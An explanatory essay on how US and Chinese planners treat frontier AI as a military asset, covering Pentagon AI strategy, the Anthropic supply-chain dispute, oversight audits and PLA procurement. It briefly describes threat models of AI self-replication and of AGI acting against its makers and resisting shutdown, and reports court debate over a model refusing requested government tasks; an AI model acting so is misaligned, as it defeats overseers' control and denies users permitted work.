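# Frontier AI as a military asset: how national security planners judge its replication, its spread and the case for a race

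## Why governments came to treat AI models as strategic assets

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, sort intelligence reports, draft plans and search computer networks for weaknesses. Over the past decade governments have come to treat them as strategic assets, which a state wants to acquire first, guard from theft and keep from its rivals. Much of the public record of this change comes from the United States. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June 2026, President Trump told US security agencies to aim for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. By then the US military was already using AI in operations. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) counts about eighteen new frontier models during its commission's eight months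 of work, and at least two US military operations, in Venezuela and Iran, with confirmed use of AI.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments. A model stops meeting this definition when better ones appear, so a country leads only as long as its developers keep producing new models.

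To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through a network of numbers, called weights, and makes many small adjustments to the weights so that the network predicts the material better. Further rounds teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months, and it produces a file of weights. Running the model afterwards takes that file and enough chips to compute each answer. One copy needs a small fraction of the chips used in training, though serving millions of users can take a great many. The computing power used for training or running a model is usually called compute.

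A model's weights are stored in files that cost almost nothing to copy, which makes a lead harder to protect. The Biden White House therefore counted weights among what it called critical technical artifacts, meaning information that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using" a model's capabilities if someone else obtained it.

The other ingredients are harder to take. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, former US deputy secretary of defense, led a national commission on AI that reported in 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they warned that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Electricity is another constraint, and US energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, according to the White House's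 *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. Skilled staff are scarce too, and the Biden White House acknowledged that the American industry owes much to immigrant scientists and engineers.

Private companies developed frontier AI, whereas radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion came out of US security institutions. Investors financed the companies because commercial customers could be expected to pay back the cost of training, while the government lacked the staff and budget to develop such models. Schmidt and Work called the shortage of people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit, and described the $40 billion they wanted for federal AI research as a modest down payment.

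The United States government is therefore a customer, buying a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", as Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Trump administration's remedy is to buy from several companies and to insist that none of them can switch off or alter a system the military depends on. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet issued with the June memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

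### Replication, copies and spread

How long a lead lasts depends on replication, in which a rival obtains a capability the leader already has. The rival can train a comparable model independently, imitate the leader's model by training on its outputs, or steal the weights. These routes differ a good deal in cost and in how easily a government can block them.

People also use "replication" to mean one owner running many copies of its own model. Jim Mitre of RAND, a US research organisation, asked senators in March 2025 what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). This could happen without a rival, given one good model and a great many chips. Two states with identical weights would therefore be unequal if one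 could run ten times as many copies.

In self-replication, an AI system copies itself to other machines and runs there, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. The concern for planners is whether the owner can still control the system, whereas with theft or imitation it is who else has the capability.

Proliferation and adoption are also distinct. A capability proliferates when it reaches states or groups that did not have it. This can take an afternoon with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. An organisation adopts a technology by changing its equipment, training and procedures to use it, which can take years. An armed group may quickly obtain a model and use it for one narrow purpose, while a large army may buy the best model available and go on working as before. Mitre told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt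 a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough, citing Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. If that holds for AI, the gap between two countries' best models is a poor guide to the gap between their armed forces.

### From drone video to a race for dominance

Project Maven began on 26 April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo from Robert Work, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). It set up a team to automate the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State and to get software into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. The department said later that year that the team was concentrating on 38 classes of objects. Work wanted AI in order to "maintain advantages" over capable adversaries, but the project's AI was a set of narrow tools for processing more footage than human analysts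 could watch. The memo contains nothing about keeping the algorithms out of foreign hands.

The team started with six members, and its tools were soon in use against Islamic State, according to a glowing early account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The project showed that the Pentagon could field commercial-style software in months. But the job was small, and success at labelling objects in video is little evidence that a whole military can reorganise around AI.

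Work then became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and which published its final report in 2021. The two wrote that America was not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era, that China was already a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also wrote that AI was spreading rapidly, often as open-source software, but that only a few big companies and powerful states might be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. These claims can both be true if the newest capability is very expensive and the capability a step behind it is cheap. Much of the later argument about AI leads depends on how long a new capability stays expensive.

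The commission (NSCAI) noted that Congress had put several of its recommendations into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 before the final report was out. The 2025 target seems to have slipped, since in June 2026 the Trump White House was still ordering agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff.

By October 2024, when President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, concern had shifted from tools to general-purpose models. The CSIS explainer *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the memorandum as nearly 40 pages long and far more comprehensive than anything before it. Biden's officials assumed that the United States had a lead and could lose it. They thought competitors might soon spend more than American developers could match without government support, and that foreign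 states "almost certainly" intended to obtain American advances and use them. The memorandum combined protection of the lead with safeguards. Private developers could voluntarily submit new models to a civilian institute for safety testing, and a companion framework banned some government uses of AI and required extra checks on others.

President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. His White House said the earlier text had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Privacy campaigners objected to losing the framework. EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies no comparable set of prohibited and high-impact uses. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, nevertheless found more continuity than change between the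 two. He seems right about the strategic premise, since both presidents held that America leads in AI, that others want what it has, and that the security agencies must adopt the technology faster.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 states the premise most boldly, opening with the declaration that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits" (reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025), and it compares the contest to the space race. Because the plan ties these benefits to the whole industry, it covers chips, power plants, models and foreign customers. Its aim of encouraging American companies to release open-weight models is in some tension with its aim of stopping adversaries from free-riding on American innovation.

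The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found a completed public output for seven, partial implementation of 54 and work in progress on nine, and could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. Most of the evidence consisted of guidance, solicitations and site selections. The audit found no completed data centres or delivered electricity that it could credit to the plan.

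US policy had also changed. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judge that the White House's response to security weaknesses "veered" from the AI Action Plan after large jumps in the cyber capabilities of new models. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, likewise reads the June 2026 directives as a turn towards caution after a fairly hands-off start. The Wilson Center notes that in the same month the administration placed a temporary export control on a new model from the AI company Anthropic, limiting access for non-US persons. Governments had restricted exports of advanced chips for some years, but this control applied to a commercial model.

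### Five security problems

Mitre's testimony drew on a February 2025 paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Mitre described to the senators as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He and Predd sort its consequences for national security into five problems.

The first concern is a "wonder weapon", a sudden capability that gives whoever has it first a decisive edge. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that one strike leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. Whether anything like this is feasible is much disputed. AGI could also cause a slower, systemic shift in power by changing whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, and whether armies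 fight better under central or dispersed command. States that reorganise well would gain from such shifts, even if they were not the first to have AGI.

Two further problems concern actors other than rival states. AGI could serve as a "malicious mentor" that guides nonexperts through making a dangerous weapon. Mitre added that building a weapon of mass destruction takes more than knowing how, though progress in related fields is making the building easier too. AGI might also become an actor itself, with enough autonomy to operate across computer networks against its makers' intentions and, in the extreme case, to resist being turned off.

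The last problem is instability, which could come before AGI does. Governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as its capabilities, because a state that believes its rival is close to a wonder weapon has a reason to strike early, even if the belief is wrong.

In the talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that remedies for one problem can make another worse. A government that races in secret to build a wonder weapon may frighten a rival into acting first, while sharing models widely to calm that rival puts them within reach of nonexperts.

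The list also reflects its authors' national perspective. On 26 March 2025, the day after Mitre's testimony, the Canadian government and a think tank brought about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, they discussed many of the same dangers but added two that concern a middle power more: decline through adopting AI too slowly, and "global tyranny" if a single unconstrained actor controls a superintelligent system, which makes a race with an outright winner a bad outcome from Canada's point of view.

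### What a decisive race would require

All five problems give a government reason to take frontier AI seriously. They do not by themselves show that it should race, or that anyone can win. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, compares the competition to a multi-event contest and puts resilience and risk management at the core of national strategy. The space-race comparison suggests a finish line. To justify racing for a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, a planner has to accept four claims:

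1. The lead is real. The leader's models are better at the tasks that matter to a military, and not only on public benchmarks.
2. The lead lasts. Rivals cannot replicate the capability before the leader has had time to use it.
3. The leader can turn it into power. Its armed forces adopt the models, and have the compute to run them at scale, while the lead is still open.
4. That power settles the contest. Rivals cannot offset it with nuclear weapons, sabotage, sheer numbers or a late recovery.

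Each claim matters only if the ones before it hold, so doubts accumulate quickly. A planner who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four holding at about 41 per cent. The official texts support the claims unevenly. Biden's officials asserted the first and worried openly about the second. Officials repeatedly ordered faster adoption from 2017 to 2026, an implicit admission that the third does not happen automatically. If the fourth fails, a state can still have good reasons to want the best models, since better cyber defence or faster intelligence work is worth having without a final victory. But it loses the argument for accepting extreme costs and risks to finish first.

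## What the US military wants from frontier models

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its plans for frontier models in a six-page memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, issued it to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders. He wants an "AI-first" force, meaning one that redesigns its procedures as if today's AI had existed when they were first written. Seven projects are to lead this change, and most of the other orders have deadlines of 30 to 180 days.

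### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

Each Pace-Setting Project has one leader, who shows the deputy secretary its progress every month. The leaders had six months, until early July 2026, to demonstrate a first result with the people who would use it. Several of the projects depend on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Project | Area | What it is to do |
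| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite combat units with technology developers to find, test and scale new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Build better AI simulations, and tighten the loop between developing them and using them |
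| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write the playbook for building and deploying agents in office work |

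Agent Network demands the most from a model. A kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it, and Hegseth does not specify which steps a person must approve. Open Arsenal's promise of weapons in hours is hard to take literally because factories do not work that fast, though engineers could perhaps rewrite an existing weapon's software in that time. Project Grant, the vaguest of the seven, seems to involve using AI to work out how an adversary responds to pressure.

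Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow these. Hegseth requires anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data to justify the refusal within seven days, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

### A race without a finish line

Hegseth assumes that military AI is a race, that it will remain one "for the foreseeable future", and that the United States is ahead. He dates the American lead in integrating AI to President Trump's first term, but he doesn't measure it and, in the unclassified text, names no rival. The American advantages he lists include computing power, the companies that build the models, capital markets, and data from two decades of operations that "no other military can replicate". He is probably right that nobody else has such data, but much of it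 comes from campaigns against insurgents and may be of limited use in a war with China.

Hegseth argues from these premises for faster adoption. "Speed wins", he writes, and he wants the department to treat adoption rates and cycle times (how long it takes to field a tool, hear from its users and improve it) as decisive. This bears on the third of the four claims that a decisive race requires, that a lead can be turned into power. Hegseth does not promise a final victory, and a race that goes on indefinitely looks more like ordinary military competition than like the space race. His argument would hold even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, because the side that used them better would still gain. It would be much weaker if adopting quickly meant adopting badly. He plans to judge the effort by system usage and "mission impact", but usage is far easier to measure.

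### New models within 30 days

Hegseth thinks the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. He therefore tells the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, to arrange for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. A supplier's ability to meet this deadline becomes a primary criterion in buying models. The military would still get a new model up to a month after the public, including foreign users, so any advantage has to come from its own data, its compute and how its people use the model.

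Replacing models this often is difficult because each version normally goes through security testing and then needs authorisation to operate on government networks. Hegseth counts delays in testing, certification and authorisation among the "blockers", and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. He also wants modular systems, so that a programme can swap models without the main contractor's help. The department is trying out AI agents on some of the authorisation paperwork, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

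Adding new suppliers has taken far longer than 30 days. The Pentagon announced its partnership to put OpenAI's ChatGPT on GenAI.mil on 9 February (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). In June, OpenAI was planning a July launch, but the department didn't announce the addition of ChatGPT, along with xAI's Grok, until August (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Updating a model from a company already on the platform should be much quicker.

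### "Any lawful use" and imperfect alignment

A developer's usage policy lists what its customers agree not to do with a model. Hegseth wants models without any terms that could limit lawful military applications, and he gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The law and the department's own rules would then be the only limits. He also objects to what he calls ideological "tuning" of models, and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days.

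In his best-known sentence, he writes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that he repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX that month.

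Hegseth estimates neither risk, and his judgment is easier to defend for some of the seven projects than for others. A model that misreads an instruction while drafting a report wastes an afternoon, but a similar mistake in Agent Network could put the wrong building on a target list. The memorandum applies the same rule to both. Delay does real harm in war, and no model is perfectly aligned, so commanders will have to use imperfect ones. That is a reason to decide how much error each use can tolerate, which Hegseth does not do.

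### What personnel use the models for

Most of the public data on the seven projects concerns GenAI.mil. At the start of the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, through what James Mazol, deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, called "homebrew, bespoke models". GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and passed one million users within two months. The department had about 1.5 million AI users by May 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*), and GenAI.mil had 1.7 million by early July.

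The September figures conflict. Mazol told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from a top defence official. Mazol's figure matches the one from July, so it was probably out of date.

Both totals include people who have barely tried the tools. Mazol said about half a million people, or one in six of the department's personnel, use generative AI "pretty much every day". That is still a very fast start for an organisation of this size. Users had built more than 100,000 agents by the summer.

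Much of the work the military wants from frontier models is clerical. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours without AI and that AI can help draft in five. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so AI could save a lot of staff time if the drafts are good enough to use, though this would not be evidence that it helps the armed forces fight better.

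There is less evidence about uses in combat. According to a Pentagon official cited by Harper, more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Michael said in May that warfighting was still the main focus, and that the aim was to make decisions faster and strikes more precise.

Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, is worried about a shortage of compute. "We don't have the capacity", he told the September conference, adding that industry had the same problem. He wants to match the size of each model to its job to cut running costs. This is in tension with Hegseth's demand for the "latest and greatest" models at every level of the force. The shortage will probably get worse as the department extends frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

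### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a close supplier to the US government before the two became opponents in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their earlier relationship. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

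In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Michael traded emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from December to early March.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for restricting fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's frontier models were too unreliable to power them, and that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought the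 law had not caught up with AI, and that this was the only reason such use would be lawful. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

The department argued that elected officials and the law should settle such questions, and that no supplier should have a veto. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If so, the two restrictions would have barely limited the department, and giving them up would have made little practical difference to Anthropic, so the two sides were arguing mostly about who decides.

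Michael also complained that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. No commander would want to depend on such a call. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the general point that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage.

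Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

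Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company the same day, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here".

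### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war than to one company's possible losses.

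Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company showed, without rebuttal, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but could not punish one for speaking.

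On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

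The courts disagreed partly because the statutes before them are worded differently. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Katsas read "manipulate" as not requiring bad intent, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

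The judges also focused on different stages in a model's life. Lin dealt mainly with whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. Katsas was concerned with training, when a developer can build in refusals, and he worried that a defence system might "fail to engage". Lin's answer was that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it. Such tests will catch refusals in situations the testers think of but offer less assurance about others, so Katsas's worry has some force. It applies about as much to every other supplier, since all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

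The courts also saw the record differently. Katsas noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin found that in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Both courts also considered a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation, which in Katsas's view left the department unsure whether the model would perform. Lin wrote that an Anthropic executive had only raised a question with a software vendor, and that Amodei had then told the department the company had no objection.

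Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). While the case is still open, the surviving designation lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work.

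Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael, in a television interview on 20 November, still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These complaints go beyond the two restrictions Anthropic had insisted on in the talks. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon had itself used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war.

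The episode makes a national lead harder for planners to estimate, because the United States may have the best models while its armed forces cannot use some of them. The loss is limited as long as other American companies are close behind Anthropic and accept the department's terms. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

### Why the NSA kept testing Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, is part of the Department of War. Even so, it began using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, about a month after the designation. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April along with a programme for defensive cybersecurity work, briefed senior officials on it and gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by the district court, the NSA and NASA were starting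 to deploy the model while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies.

The main reason was Mythos's capabilities. Given its two jobs, the NSA needs to know what vulnerabilities such a model can find, whoever makes it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that officials were handling it across the government because of its skill at finding and patching vulnerabilities.

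The ban was also less strict than it sounded. Lin's injunction of 26 March had suspended the president's order to all agencies, and the Pentagon's own removal order gave its components 180 days to comply, until about the start of September. It is less clear how starting to use a new Anthropic model was compatible with an order to remove the old ones.

The government gave Lin no evidence to explain the collaboration, and she inferred from the collaboration that officials had never really feared sabotage. That is reasonable, but an agency can distrust a supplier and still want to examine its most powerful hacking tool, and testing a model is a much smaller commitment than building it into a weapon. By June the administration was also restricting foreign access to one of Anthropic's models, so it was protecting the company's technology as an asset while calling the company a risk.

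### Who checks the systems

If the department accepts imperfect alignment in exchange for speed, the people who look for the flaws matter a lot. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on them on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan, 29 were still incomplete in April.

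The division runs a working council where parts of the department share solutions, but the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told the GAO that during that time they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI. But officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reports. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, though a careful team ought to find some. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an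 early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring is the most troubling finding, because a department that fields models quickly has to catch more of their errors in use.

Hegseth and the GAO disagree about how oversight affects the speed of AI adoption. Hegseth lists test and evaluation policies among the things that can slow fielding. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the GAO thinks responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster, while missing staff and an idle council hold adoption back. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI". He has a good point about weapons, since troops need to know where a system fails before they can rely on it. Hegseth's impatience is more reasonable for AI that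 drafts reports.

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing gap, but had done neither by 22 October. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September that they were concerned that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance".

Congress has also asked the department to look further ahead. Many of the programmes in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 involve AI, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the National Defense University, and committee drafts of the act called for governance frameworks and teams to assess models. The act also requires a steering committee on AI futures and AGI. The public record does not make clear whether the department has set up the committee, and no report from it had surfaced by early December 2026. Hegseth's memorandum does not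 mention AGI, though it refers to classified annexes.

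## How China and other states see military AI

Hegseth did not name a rival in his unclassified memorandum, but American planners mostly have China in mind. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, were writing about wars run largely by AI years before ChatGPT. They call this "intelligentized warfare". The Chinese government adopted the term in its 2019 defence white paper, saying such warfare was "on the horizon".

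### Intelligentized warfare

*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), written for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, follows the Chinese debate on military AI through *PLA Daily* and other Chinese-language publications. Chinese theorists divide modern war into stages. In mechanized warfare, armies win by destroying people and equipment. In informatized warfare, they win by having better information and by paralysing the enemy's command, for instance with cyberattacks. Intelligentized warfare adds AI that helps commanders decide, and machines that do most of the fighting at the front while people direct them from the rear.

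In a 2019 article that Iida summarises, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science outlined which decisions they would hand to machines. They would let AI command air defence, missile defence and network defence, where people react too slowly, unless the situation is politically sensitive or unusually complex. AI could also take over part of campaign planning. People would still decide when to start and end the fighting, and would control any weapon that can cause mass casualties. Some writers go further, such as Li Minghai of the National Defense University, who thinks AI might one day make strategic decisions with no human involvement.

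PLA writers are particularly interested in drone swarms. A swarm of hundreds or thousands of cheap aircraft could keep operating after losing some of them, and the enemy might spend more to stop it than the PLA spent to build it. PLA writers also want to fight in the "cognitive domain", which means attacking enemy commanders' judgment and will to resist.

PLA thinkers disagree about whether military AI amounts to a revolution or just a more advanced kind of informatized warfare. Iida suspects they disagree because they make different guesses about how fast AI will improve. Those who expect machines to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon foresee a completely different kind of war. Most of the articles date from 2017 to 2020, before language models were very useful, so they are a better guide to what PLA thinkers hoped for than to what the PLA does with AI today.

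It is also uncertain how official these ideas were. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm in the 2020 edition of its textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*. But Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, wrote a year after that edition that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. Both could be right, since a military can teach an idea long before ordering anyone to carry it out.

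For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 59 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics had published between 2020 and 2022. They found that these experts saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the US military, but that many worried the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding it.

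### What the PLA is buying

High-level plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, as CSET warned in an earlier study. Purchasing records are more useful, and the PLA publishes a surprising number of them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*.

The PLA asked for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, detect ships and submarines, generate deepfakes and recover deleted data from phones. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were aimed at American strengths at sea and in space. The researchers think the PLA is especially keen on software that supports commanders' decisions because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgment.

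Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. This looks like experimenting and prototyping, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Their collection excludes classified purchases, which may include the most important projects. A request also doesn't show whether anyone delivered a system that worked.

Contract awards are a step closer to actual use. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 awards with a published value came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. By comparison, China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. From May to December 2024 there were 1,249 awards, a fifth more than the 1,039 in the same months of 2023. The data include virtual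 reality platforms and logistics systems, so not all of the $535.5 million went to AI in the narrow sense.

China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to help the PLA benefit from commercial technology, and there are signs that it is working. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two PLA contracts, about three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, but eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were still state-owned firms and research institutes with defence ties. Most of the newer suppliers are not under US sanctions, which makes it harder for Washington to slow the PLA by cutting off a few familiar defence companies.

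### DeepSeek and other language models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, became famous in early 2025 for a cheap open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. PLA units were asking for its models within weeks. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders in 2025 and only one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's model family, according to the Taipei Times (2025). These numbers are tiny for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and Cheung and Lau call the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek "nascent".

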